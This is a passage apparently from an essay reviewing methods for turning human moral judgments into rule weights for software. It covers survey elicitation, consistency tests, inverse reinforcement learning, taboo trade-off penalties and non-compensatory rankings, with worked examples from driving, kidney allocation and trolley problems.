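soldiers. At the baseline weight of 0.61, this is 1.25 soldiers when equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive, and 2.5 when four times as many soldiers survive as civilians. A designer who wanted software to follow these judgments would need a penalty that rises as more civilians die, and quoting a single exchange rate would be misleading.

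Even the curve is awkward to use outside the survey. It calculates civilians "spared" by subtracting civilian deaths from the number that would save all the soldiers. Killing no civilians counts as sparing 2 million people in one scenario and 6 million in another. A real situation would have no such number, so the designer would have to choose one, and the exchange rate would depend on that choice.

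The fitted α also describes an average respondent who may not resemble anyone in the sample. As with the Moral Machine averages, very different people could produce the same result. Even a population that gave only extreme answers could match the whole curve, if people switched from one extreme to the other at trade-off rates that were spread out in the right way. Most people did compromise, so this can't fully explain the curve. But we can't tell how many people the function describes from its excellent fit to the averages (an R² of 0.9975).

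### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues wanted to explain moral judgment rather than set penalties for software, and they mainly challenged the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. On this theory, people feel an emotional alarm against harming an innocent person and use slower reasoning to count the lives saved. Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested in 2012 that people experience the alarm as an absolute demand, which they can't weigh against other values. They called this speculative and invited others to test it. If it were true, people should give only extreme answers to the war dilemma, because any bombing would set off the alarm.

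Guzmán and colleagues argue instead that people have a mental system that builds a temporary ranking of the possible outcomes and picks the best one available. To test the alternative, they simulated people who gave consistent extreme answers, then randomly added as many compromises as real respondents made. Only 39% of the simulated people had no violations, compared with 71% of real respondents.

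In *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny that people can…* (2023), Greene objected that his theory leaves room for compromises. According to Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues in *Reply to Greene* (2023), he argued that the theory also allows people to respond to incentives, and cited earlier work on how the brain integrates emotional reactions with assessments of the benefits. They answer that this work tested only how acceptable people find extreme options. They also say that Greene never addressed their central result, that the compromises were consistent. The simulation with mixed answers showed that responding to incentives is not enough to produce this consistency.

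The reply succeeds against the idea of an alarm that nobody can override, at least for most people in this dilemma, but it is less convincing as a refutation of every dual-process theory. If someone's emotional aversion and their count of lives saved each contributed to a total in a fixed way, and they always chose the option with the highest total, their answers would satisfy GARP. Cosmides and colleagues are right that Greene's theory doesn't specify such a step, but he could add one. For someone who only wants to fit weights, it makes little difference whether the total comes from one mental system or two.

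A more important problem for elicitation is that people can pass the test without weighing anything. Guzmán and colleagues claim that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect GARP, and that conscious reasoning can't either, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But someone who thinks splitting the difference is fair might always choose to kill half of the civilians, rounding up to the nearest million. This person would compromise in all 15 scenarios that allow it and never violate GARP, because the same answers would come from maximising the number of civilians spared times the number of soldiers saved, with ties going to the option that saves more people in total.

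Respondents as a group did not follow this rule. In the scenarios with intermediate options, someone following it would save roughly half of the soldiers regardless of how many were saved per civilian, but the average share saved rose with that number. Some individuals may still have followed the rule, and a function fitted to their answers would assign them a weight like anyone else. Researchers could look for them by checking whose answers stay at the midpoint when the number of soldiers saved per civilian changes.

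GARP tests only the answers, so it also applies to language models, which some designers use instead of people to judge actions. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) asked 39 models to answer five moral questions together, such as whether it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many. Each model did this 161 times, each time choosing from a different limited set of answers. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulations that chose at random from the same sets. About two would have done so by luck, so some of the models probably had fairly stable rankings, but most were not clearly better than chance. Some inconsistency was unavoidable because the limited sets could leave out a model's preferred answer. The study also covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

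Andrews also proposes penalising inconsistency during training, which would require no human labels. This could make a learned moral score more coherent, but it can't replace human judgments about what the score should favour. A model that gave civilians' lives no weight, and always chose to bomb as many as necessary to save every soldier, would have no GARP violations.

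## Inferring weights from behaviour

Survey respondents judge imaginary cases, so they lose nothing by claiming more respect for a rule than they have. Behaviour is another source of evidence, because people reveal something about how much a rule matters to them when they give up something real to keep it or break it for a real gain. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to try to turn this evidence into numbers. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and penalties and finds the behaviour that earns the most. IRL reverses this by starting with recorded behaviour, known as demonstrations, and finding rewards and penalties that would explain it.

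Suppose a driver runs a red light when this saves five minutes but waits when it would save three. If time is the only thing to gain, and the driver always takes the option with the higher score, the driver's penalty for running the light is between three and five minutes. A second driver never runs red lights, although doing so would sometimes have saved up to five minutes. This driver's penalty must be at least five minutes, but it could be six minutes or an hour, or the driver could hold an absolute rule.

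A survey designer could ask the second driver about saving an hour, or a life. An observer sees only the situations the driver happens to meet, and can't vary one feature at a time as a conjoint design does. If the first driver runs lights mostly at night, when the junctions are empty, a penalty of three to five minutes may be far too low for a busy junction at noon.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

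Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that behaviour alone does not determine the rewards behind it. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward and penalty leaves the exchange rate unchanged. But the first driver's choices also fit a reward of zero for everything, as any behaviour would, because every option is then equally good.

We also learn little from behaviour about how people rank the options they reject. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of someone who always chooses option *a* over *b* and *c*. Any rewards that rank *a* first will explain this, whichever of *b* and *c* is worse. If a driver always takes the legal main road, we can't tell whether they think it is worse to speed through a village or to run a red light. A self-driving car that finds the main road closed may have to choose between those same risks, at lower speeds.

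### The maximum-entropy version

Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose among the candidate rewards in 2008. They assume that people usually do what earns the most but sometimes do not, and that a course of action τ becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward R(τ) rises:

P(τ) ∝ e^R(τ)

In the maximum-entropy model, a route with a reward one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be taken, and a route with a reward two units higher is about 7.4 times as likely. When chance affects what happens, the formula also includes the probability of each event along the way. With only two options, this is the logistic choice model. The maximum-entropy model gets its name because it uses the most spread-out probability distribution that matches the demonstrators' average behaviour, and so adds the fewest further assumptions. A reward of zero for everything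 no longer fits, because it would make all routes equally likely.

To fit a penalty, the software repeatedly compares how often the model breaks the rule with how often the demonstrators did. Suppose a driver meets ten red lights, would save four minutes by running each one, and runs three. With no penalty, the model would run about 98% of the lights, so the software raises the penalty until the model runs 30%. The model's log-odds of running a light are 4 − w, where w is the penalty in minutes. The log-odds of 30% are −0.85, so w is 4.85 minutes.

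The driver who never runs a light is still a problem, because the record sets no upper limit on the penalty. If this driver waited at 20 lights, and running each would have saved five minutes, a penalty of 10 minutes gives that record a probability of 87%, and a penalty of 15 gives it 99.9%. Every further increase improves the fit slightly. The software will therefore report a number that depends on when training stopped, or on a built-in preference for small penalties, and the number will look just like a measured one.

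### Learning penalties on a grid

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, use the maximum-entropy model to learn penalties for breaking unstated rules. They call their method MESC-IRL. A soft constraint, in their terms, is a rule with a finite penalty. They assume that the researcher already knows the reward for the task itself, and write

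R_total = R_task − R_residual

where the residual is a weighted sum of features such as entering a forbidden square or making a forbidden move. This is a blended objective with a known outcome score. During fitting, the task reward stays fixed and only the penalties change, so the penalties have to come out in units of the task reward. If the task reward is −1 per minute, a residual penalty of 4 means four minutes.

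Fixing the task reward removes the ambiguity about scale, but the exponential formula still makes the inferred penalty depend on the unit of measurement. The driver who ran three of the ten lights had a penalty of 4.85 minutes. If the researcher measures the task reward in seconds, each light is worth 240, and the penalty comes out at 240.85 seconds, or 4.01 minutes. The answers differ because a one-unit difference in reward has the same effect on the odds whether the unit is a second or a minute. Measuring in seconds therefore amounts to assuming that the driver makes far fewer mistakes. A researcher who observed the driver at lights with different gains could also estimate the driver's randomness, but MESC-IRL has no parameter for it.

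Because the fitted penalty is a residual, it will also absorb anything the driver cares about that the assumed task reward omits, such as the risk of a crash. Glazier and colleagues list an unknown task reward as a problem for future work.

The tests of MESC-IRL used grids of 81 squares, where an agent had to travel from a start to a goal. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 4 for each straight move and about 5.7 for each diagonal move. Each random grid had six blue squares, six green squares and six others that were individually constrained. The penalty for violating any constraint was 50 points. In the harder version, one move in ten sent the agent in a random direction. A computer generated all the demonstrations, in ten sets of 100.

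To score the results, Glazier and colleagues converted each learned penalty into a probability that a constraint exists. They counted a false alarm when there was no constraint and this probability was too high by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.2, there were almost no false alarms, even with few demonstrations, and the learned agents moved much like the demonstrators. On absolute constraints, the method did about as well as, or better than, an earlier method designed for them. The learned penalties also helped on new grids. After learning from 50 demonstrations on one grid, the software received 50 more on a grid with a different layout. Over 50 repetitions, it learned faster and earned more reward on the second grid than software that started from scratch there.

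These are good results for detecting rules, but they provide little evidence about how well the method measures a penalty's size. A penalty of 50 justifies a detour of up to 12 extra straight moves, since 12 × 4 = 48. On a grid nine squares wide, the way around a forbidden square is usually much shorter, so the demonstrations would have looked almost the same with a penalty of 100 or an absolute ban. All the penalties were also equal, so the tests can't show whether the method distinguishes a serious violation from a minor one.

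Glazier and colleagues left missed constraints out of the score because demonstrations contain no information about a forbidden square that no sensible path would cross. This is fair for a test of path-finding, but less reassuring for software that may later have a reason to cross that square, since the score would not show that it had missed the constraint.

The demonstrators were programs with known penalties, so the experiments can show only that the algorithm finds penalties of the kind it assumes. They do not show whether human drivers have such penalties or how large these are. Singh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their survival-game study, where one version of the training objective came from comparisons they had labelled with their own rule. They describe this as distilling a stated ethic rather than learning ethics from behaviour.

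### Imitating human hesitation

MESC-IRL began as part of a larger system. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) combined it with multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention shifts between considerations while they decide. In the paper's example, a student chooses between a healthy salad, a tasty burrito and a vegetable pasta that is moderately healthy and tasty. At each moment the student thinks about taste with probability 0.55 and health with probability 0.45. Options that do well on the quality the student is thinking about gain support, similar options compete with each other, and the student eventually picks the option with the most support.

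In the software, the two considerations are finishing the task and respecting the learned constraints. A simpler alternative to the attention model is to take a weighted average of the action probabilities that each consideration would give on its own. Suppose the task would give three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constraints would give them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Whatever the weights, the middle action averages 1/3, and at least one of the others averages 1/3 or more. People often favour compromises, but averaging can't make the middle action the single most likely choice here, whereas the attention model can.

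The experiment used 100 simulated grids, with 200 demonstrations each from a program that followed an optimal policy. At every weighting of task against constraints, the attention model reached the goal in fewer steps than the weighted average did. It also broke fewer constraints and behaved more like the demonstrator. However, resembling an optimal program is an odd test for a model meant to capture human departures from optimal choice. Glazier and colleagues also set the balance between task and constraints themselves, in steps of 0.1, and left experiments with people for later. Their theoretical argument about compromises therefore supports the model's human likeness better than their simulations do.

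### Learning what a value means first

Many moral considerations are harder to recognise than a red light and must be defined before anyone can weigh them. In their 2026 work on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn a score for each value from comparisons of action sequences, which indicate how much better one sequence serves a value such as sustainability than another does. They then apply maximum-entropy IRL to each agent's behaviour to find the weights that the agent puts on those scores.

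The method assumes that everyone understands the values in roughly the same way. A sequence's score on a value must be the sum of the scores of its steps, and an agent's overall score must be a weighted sum with no negative weights. Agents must also choose by their values, using personal goals and other motives only to break ties. This is a strong assumption, since a driver who is late for work may put arriving on time ahead of those values. The model has no separate penalty for breaking a rule, so a violation matters only through its effects, such as detection and punishment, unless respect for the rule is itself one of the values.

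Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two sets of simulated agents. The first were firefighters in a burning building, who balanced following professional practice against saving lives regardless of the consequences. The scores learned in the first step ranked over 98% of test pairs correctly, and the second step recovered every agent's weights to within about 0.002.

The conditions favoured the algorithm, though. It received the exact frequencies of each agent's actions instead of a limited number of recordings. The simulated firefighters also chose randomly according to the same exponential formula that the algorithm assumed.

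The second set of agents chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. They cared to different degrees about sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The learned weights reproduced every agent's routes exactly, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
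|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The agent in the first row gave no weight to sustainability, but its behaviour suggests a weight of 15%. On these roads, fast routes also tend to use less fuel, so an agent that gives weight only to time behaves much like one that gives weight to both time and fuel. To tell them apart, an observer would need to see the agent choose between a fast route that wastes fuel and a slow one that saves it, and watching more of the same choices would not help. The same problem arises with moral rules whenever following them is also prudent.

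### What happens with real people?

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, tried a related method on survey answers, not actual journeys, from 388 Swiss train travellers. Each traveller chose between two train connections nine times, for 3,492 choices in total. The researchers assumed that travellers cared about time, cost and comfort, and defined a connection as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains.

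One set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of the choices, but it put 0.99 of the weight on comfort. It seems unlikely that Swiss travellers are indifferent to price and travel time. In 28% of the comparisons, one connection had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so the definition of comfort did not determine which was more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not constrain how the model ranked comfort in these cases, and suspect that the rankings were fitted to the travellers' choices. A large weight on comfort may therefore reflect other things included in the model's learned measure of comfort. Sorting the travellers into three groups raised the match to 84.5%, though the largest group still had a comfort weight of 0.92.

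A rule weight could go wrong in the same way. If a model also infers which unclear cases count as "betraying a confidence", it can classify as betrayals actions that respondents disliked for other reasons. The fitted penalty would then predict their answers well without measuring their attitude to betrayal.

*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023) is based on how people behaved in an online cooking game. The players were 300 American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They scored 10 points for each onion soup they delivered within a 60-second round. In the first round, the player's onions were close to the stove, while a computer-controlled chef next door had to walk much further. The player could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time for their own cooking.

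Oliveira and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to learn separate reward functions for Latino and White players from 2,958 recordings of what players did after picking up an onion. Players gave the onion away in 476 of these recordings. Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players. Sharing also had a higher value relative to cooking in the reward function learned from Latino players, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts.

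This is evidence that IRL can detect a difference in how people treat others, but it does not provide a usable weight. Oliveira and colleagues let a neural network learn the whole reward and then rescaled it, so their measure of altruism has no units. If they had fixed the game score as the task reward, as MESC-IRL does, they could have estimated how many points a player would give up to help. Even that figure would not be a penalty for breaking a rule, because helping a slower cook is a kindness rather than a rule.

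The group averages also hide most of the variation, since gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation together explained only 8% of the differences in sharing. And people changed how much they shared depending on how others treated them. In the second round, players swapped sides, and the computer-controlled chef gave onions to half of them. Those players shared much more in the third round than in the first, while the others did not change. A weight learned from the third round would therefore have depended on whether the player had just received help.

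Some of the players who kept their onions may have been following the instructions rather than acting selfishly, since the stated goal was to cook as many soups as possible. Others may have struggled with the controls. About one player in ten delivered a soup or helped fewer than four times in three rounds.

### Fines, mistakes and habits

Drivers also wait at red lights for reasons other than respect for the rule. Suppose a driver runs a light only when it saves more than four minutes, expects a 2% chance of a $150 fine, and would pay $1 to save a minute. The expected fine is $3, which is equivalent to three minutes. The remaining minute covers everything else, which may include fear of a crash. If a self-driving car's outcome score already includes fines and crashes, a rule weight of four minutes counts them twice, just as a survey can count the loss of patients' trust twice.

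Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat punishment as part of the world. This would separate the effect of the fine from the weight the driver gives the rule, but only if the researcher knows how likely the driver thinks a fine is. A driver who thinks every junction has a camera will wait more often than the real chance of a fine would justify. A researcher with no record of that belief will mistake the extra caution for a stronger conscience.

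Mistakes usually make a rule look weaker. A driver who would never knowingly run a red light might still fail to notice one in fifty. If running each light would save a minute, the maximum-entropy model gives 1 − w = ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.9, so the penalty w is 4.9 minutes. A car using that penalty would run a red light to save five minutes, even though the driver's rule is absolute. Habit can make a rule look stronger. Someone who stops at an empty junction at three in the morning may do so without thinking, and might agree on reflection that waiting there is pointless.

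These mistakes all bias the estimate in the same direction, so collecting more data would not average them out. Researchers could look for some of them directly, for example by using eye tracking to exclude lights the driver did not see. They could also compare junctions with and without cameras to estimate how much of the penalty is fear of a fine.

### Should software copy what people do?

A driver who runs a light when late for work may regret it and want other drivers, and their own car, to do better. IRL will treat the lapse as evidence that the driver puts a lower penalty on running lights. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that people sometimes act against their values, while software should follow them consistently. But consistency makes the problem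 worse if the weights are inferred from lapses. If the penalty is equivalent to four minutes of delay, a car that maximises the score will run every light that saves five minutes, including those the driver would have stopped at.

It may be better to ask people about behaviour than to infer everything from it. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues consider it risky to learn from behaviour traces because the learned rewards may only separate the best conduct from the rest. They instead ask agents to compare pairs of action sequences on each value and overall. As the software learns, the agents also compare its attempts, and the meanings of the values, the weights and the behaviour are updated together.

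Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated firefighters and 28 simulated users of a self-driving car that balances speed, comfort and pedestrian safety. The learned value systems matched 96.8% of the firefighters' test comparisons and 90.8% of the car users'. The method from the train study, which learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, matched 91.5% for the firefighters. But when the researchers trained software on the rewards that this earlier method had learned, the resulting firefighters were incompetent. Software trained to maximise a reward can find actions that the comparisons never covered, where the learned rewards may be badly wrong. High accuracy on comparisons therefore doesn't show that a set of weights is fit for use.

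Researchers could ask the same kind of question about conduct by showing drivers recordings of their own decisions at red lights and asking which ones a self-driving car should copy. Suppose all the recorded decisions together imply a penalty of four minutes, but the ones drivers stand by imply twenty. The higher figure isn't necessarily right, since people may disown a decision only because someone is asking about it. But a designer would at least know there are two figures to choose between.

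Which penalty to use depends partly on what the software is for. Glazier and colleagues (2021) suggest that a model of human trade-offs could be used to anticipate people's poor decisions and warn them. That system needs the four-minute penalty because it has to predict when the driver will run the light. There is more reason to use the twenty-minute penalty in a car that makes the decision itself.

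## What to do when people refuse to trade or do not use weights

A fitting program returns a rule weight even when some respondents would never break the rule. Suppose 60% of the people in the invented survey have the same weights as before, with an exchange rate of three lives per violation. The other 40% keep the rule whatever the stakes. One model fitted to everybody's answers, at stakes from one to nine lives, then gives the last column:

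| Extra lives saved | People with weights who break the rule | All respondents who break it | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 28% |
| 5 | 73% | 44% | 38% |
| 9 | 95% | 57% | 60% |
| 20 (not asked) | nearly 100% | 60% | 95% |

The fitted weights are 0.22 per life and 1.60 per violation, which gives an exchange rate of about seven lives per violation. Nobody in the survey has that rate. The model's predictions are within about six percentage points of the answers it was fitted to, so a quick look at the fit would not reveal the problem. But the model is badly wrong at 20 lives, where it predicts that almost everyone will break the rule.

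### How refusal appears in the data

In pooled answers, refusal to trade looks like a plateau, where the share of people who break the rule stops rising even as the stakes grow. A survey whose highest stake is nine lives barely reaches that plateau.

A person who refuses to trade makes the same choice at every stake, so the fitted penalty for breaking the rule grows without limit, as it did for the driver who never ran a red light. The same can happen with someone who does trade. If a person always keeps the rule for one or three lives and always breaks it for five or nine, both fitted weights grow without limit, because larger weights always make such a clean switch more probable. The ratio of the weights, which is this person's exchange rate, still stays between three and five lives, while the refuser's has no upper limit. A built-in preference for small weights hides this difference, so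 it helps to look at the raw answers first.

Inattentive people can also give the same answer throughout. A few questions in which no option breaks a rule, such as whether to save one person or five, will catch most of them.

Other people reject the question itself, which economists call a protest answer. *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that asked participants to name a fair price for a pen a man was selling. A relatively large share refused when he had received the pen as thanks for helping a fellow student. As with skipped questions, a researcher can't simply delete these refusals or count them as votes for keeping a rule.

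### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have two main accounts of why people refuse. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) describes values that people resist trading off against other values, especially economic ones. It proposes that these values express absolute rules about actions rather than results. Someone with a protected value for fish species thinks it is wrong to *cause* an extinction, which differs from wanting as few extinctions as possible. The theory therefore predicts that such people will pay little attention to quantities.

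The usual test offers three responses to an action such as causing the extinction of a fish species. People can say that they do not object, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it is unacceptable however great the benefits. Those who pick the last response count as having a protected value.

The psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock distinguish trade-offs by what is on each side. In their account, people treat some values, such as human life and friendship, as sacred and others, such as money, as secular. Giving up something sacred for something secular is a taboo trade-off, choosing between two sacred values is a tragic one, and exchanging two secular values is routine. Breaking a confidence to save a life would usually be tragic, while breaking it to raise a company's profits would be taboo, so a survey that covers only saving lives can miss many of the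 refusals.

Chorus and colleagues adapt an example from Harel and Porat that shows why this matters for a single score. A government might spend up to €2 million on flood defences to save one life, and might also accept torturing a terror suspect to save one life. Software that used both exchange rates would accept torturing a suspect to prevent €2 million of property damage. Most people who accept the first two trades would reject the third, but a blended objective with constant weights that allows the first two must also allow the third.

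People who hold protected values do not always ignore consequences. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates three scenarios. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but kill off some species downstream. Half the students read that two species would be lost downstream, then stated the largest loss at which they would still open the dam. The other half said whether they would open it at losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species.

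Students with protected values accepted smaller losses than other students when they had to state a limit, but larger losses when they answered the series of yes-or-no questions. Students who held more of the three relevant protected values had lower average limits in the first format (a correlation of −0.57) and higher ones in the second (0.38). Bartels and Medin suggest that stating a limit draws attention to whether to act at all, whereas a series of losses implies that some trade is expected and draws attention to the net benefit. They compare this to an owner who is reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price but, after deciding to sell, may want the best possible price out of respect for it.

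The study was small, and the difference was not reliable in a scenario about famine, where most students had a protected value. The measure of attention to quantity is also ambiguous, because students got the highest score by saying yes to all five losses. Opening the dam saved more species than it killed in every question, so students who just wanted to act would have given the same answers. Asking about a loss of 22 species would distinguish them from students who were attending to quantity. Even so, a researcher who used only one of these formats could have reached the opposite conclusion about whether protected values go with a heavy penalty for causing extinctions.

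*Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) found a similar effect of format. Rules mattered when people judged each option alone, and total harm mattered when they judged options side by side. Pairwise comparisons always put options side by side, so they may encourage trade-offs from people who would not otherwise make them.

### A penalty for making the trade

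Chorus and colleagues kept the logistic choice model and added a penalty for taboo trade-offs. The score of a proposed policy, compared with leaving things as they are, is

V = Σ β_m x_m + τI

where x_m is the change in feature m and β_m is its weight. I is 1 if the policy makes something sacred worse while making something secular better, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ should be negative. It applies in only one direction, since nobody objects to spending money to save lives.

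One study asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 versions of a national road scheme. Each version raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. Nine versions contained at least one taboo trade-off.

In one of these, tax and injuries fell while travel time and deaths rose. With the fitted weights, its score is 1.05 + 1.01 − 0.57 − 0.69 − 0.44 = 0.36, where the last number is the taboo penalty. Keeping the status quo scores 0.63, so predicted support is 43%. The model without a penalty predicts 46%, and actual support was 42%.

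Adding the penalty improved the fit only slightly, and the penalty was significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. But leaving it out changed the other weights. Five deaths a year were as bad as about €240 of extra tax per car owner without the penalty, and about €200 with it. Without the penalty, the weight on deaths included some of people's dislike of the trade itself.

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, found a much larger distortion in a survey of 708 Dutch adults about health insurance. The standard model implied that people would pay €1.98 a month in extra premiums to save 1,000 patients. When the model included penalties for taboo trade-offs, the figure fell to €0.57. In their second survey, about organ transplants, the average penalty was not significant. They also found groups of respondents with very different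 penalties. However, they set a group's penalty to zero when it was significantly positive, because the theory rules out a liking for taboo trades, so the results partly assume the theory.

A designer could add this penalty to a blended objective as one more rule against sacrificing sacred values for secular gains. A large enough penalty would block the torture example. But the penalty depends on what other options are available, because a policy sacrifices lives for money only in comparison with some alternative. Adding a new option can therefore change how the software ranks the old ones.

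The penalty also represents reluctance, not refusal. In the Dutch road survey it was worth about €125 of tax, so a large enough tax cut would outweigh it. Smeele and colleagues distinguish people who feel this reluctance from those who always save the most lives and ignore the cost, for whom an exchange rate means nothing. When Chorus and colleagues let the penalty vary between people according to a bell curve, its average was −0.65 and its standard deviation 1.53. The bell curve probably described commuters badly, since it implies that a third of them enjoyed taboo trade-offs. It is more plausible that some had no objection and others had a very strong one.

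### How people explained their kidney decisions

Some people are willing to choose but do not use weights. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Participants first said which facts about patients should count, then made three choices between pairs of patients and explained their choices. The profiles listed expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious crimes.

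Ten of the 20 participants transformed a fact before using it, often by applying a threshold. Some thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One said that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A weighted sum counts a second dependent as much as the first, so it can't represent these views unless the researcher first recodes the facts, in different ways for different people.

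The importance of one fact could also depend on another. Two participants said that dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young. In hard cases, some participants gave each patient points, similar to a weighted sum, but others eliminated facts until they could decide based on a single one.

One participant put years of life gained first and would look at dependents "only if the first factor is close". Suppose that "close" means a difference of less than three years, and that there are three patients:

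| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 0 |

A and B are close, so A gets the kidney for having an extra dependent. B beats C for the same reason. But A and C are four years apart, so C beats A. These choices form a cycle, so no set of weights or other score can reproduce them. A consistency check would flag this person, even though they applied one clear rule throughout.

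While explaining themselves, four participants changed their minds about whether a fact should count. One first dismissed working hours, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were uncertain about some of their judgments. A weight fitted to answers given before and after a change of mind would mix two views.

These interviews are good evidence that people describe their decisions in ways that a linear sum leaves out, but weaker evidence of how people decide, because the reasons someone gives an interviewer may not be what moved them. Many participants chose adding up weighted features as the best description of how they decide, though they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Keswani and colleagues had only three choices per person, so they could not test whether a weighted sum would have predicted the answers anyway.

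### When is it all right to jump the queue?

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for people to skip a line, in scenarios drawn from a set of 25 at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. In the deli, one customer had dropped a spoon and needed another, one was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and one just wanted a sandwich.

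Participants also rated how much better or worse off the line-cutter and the people waiting would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line. Half gave these ratings before their judgments and half afterwards, but the order made no significant difference in any scenario.

Acceptance of cutting in line varied by degrees across the scenarios. If everyone had applied a flat rule against cutting, acceptance would have been low in all of them. An exception for people who don't want the main service, such as the customer who needs a spoon, could not explain the results either. Of all the ratings, the one about everybody doing the same correlated most strongly with people's judgments. It concerns the effects of letting everyone cut, which a score for the results of a single act leaves out.

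Awad and colleagues built a model with separate layers for the scenario, people's evaluations of it and the final judgment. A summary under the same title by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) reports that the model's best version predicted 78.7% of judgments in data not used to train it. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, did equally well, and the other methods scored between 71% and 77%. The comparison did not include a logistic model with one fixed penalty for cutting in line, so we can't tell from it how much the layers improve on a rule weight. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because people disagree about the same scenario.

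### Rankings and reasons instead of weights

Under a non-compensatory rule, no gain on one consideration can make up for a loss on another. The simplest such rule is a strict ranking. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses rankings to evaluate software agents in variations on the trolley problem. In one variation, a robot can do nothing while five people die, divert the trolley so that three die, or push one bystander to his death to save the rest. If the norm against personally harming someone ranks above the norm of minimising deaths, the robot should divert the trolley.

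Rosen and colleagues express this ranking as a score by giving the higher norm a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. A third norm above both would need a weight of 20,200. Each norm's score runs from 0 to 1, so certain harm to the bystander outweighs any number of deaths. The weighted sum no longer follows the ranking when the chance of harm is very small. A 0.4-percentage-point increase in the probability of pushing someone lowers the total by 200 × 0.004 = 0.8, which is less than the gain of 1 from preventing all five deaths.

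A true ranking has the opposite problem. Even a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of pushing someone would override five lives, and the lower norm would matter only when the options tie exactly on the higher one. People in the kidney interviews avoided this by ignoring small differences, but doing so can produce the cycle described above.

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, keep the weights but let circumstances change or cancel them. In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is watching. The promise and your own pleasure each have a weight of 2, so eating the cake scores 4. Giving it to your niece scores 2, because her hunger counts 3 in favour and her pleasure 2, but the fact that she stole a toy earlier counts 3 against.

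Then your mother releases you from the promise, which cancels its weight, and your niece turns out to regret the theft, which reduces the weight of that reason from 3 to 1. Eating now scores 2 and giving scores 4, so the verdict changes even though the default weights do not. Similarly, a patient's consent could cancel the penalty for passing on a medical secret.

Alcaraz and colleagues fit the weights to cases where the right answer is already known. Their program starts with ten candidate sets of weights and counts how many cases each gets right. It favours the better sets, combines parts of them, changes some weights at random, and repeats this 100 times. With 50 considerations and 200 training cases, it got about 90% of new cases right. Equal weights still got 62% to 73% right, depending on how the circumstances combined, so much of the accuracy came from knowing which considerations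 bear on which.

The program started with that knowledge, and a computer had generated all the cases from weights of the same kind. With real moral questions, someone would have to list the considerations and decide which cases are settled. If people refuse to trade in the contested cases, fitting weights to the settled ones means extrapolating to the questions people declined to answer.

The table applies each approach to an assistant that could break a confidence, assuming an exchange rate of three lives where the approach uses one:

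| Approach | When the assistant breaks the confidence |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight | To save more than three lives, or for any other gain with the same score |
| Strict ranking, with confidentiality first | Never, if it can avoid doing so |
| Threshold | To save more than three lives, after which only consequences count |
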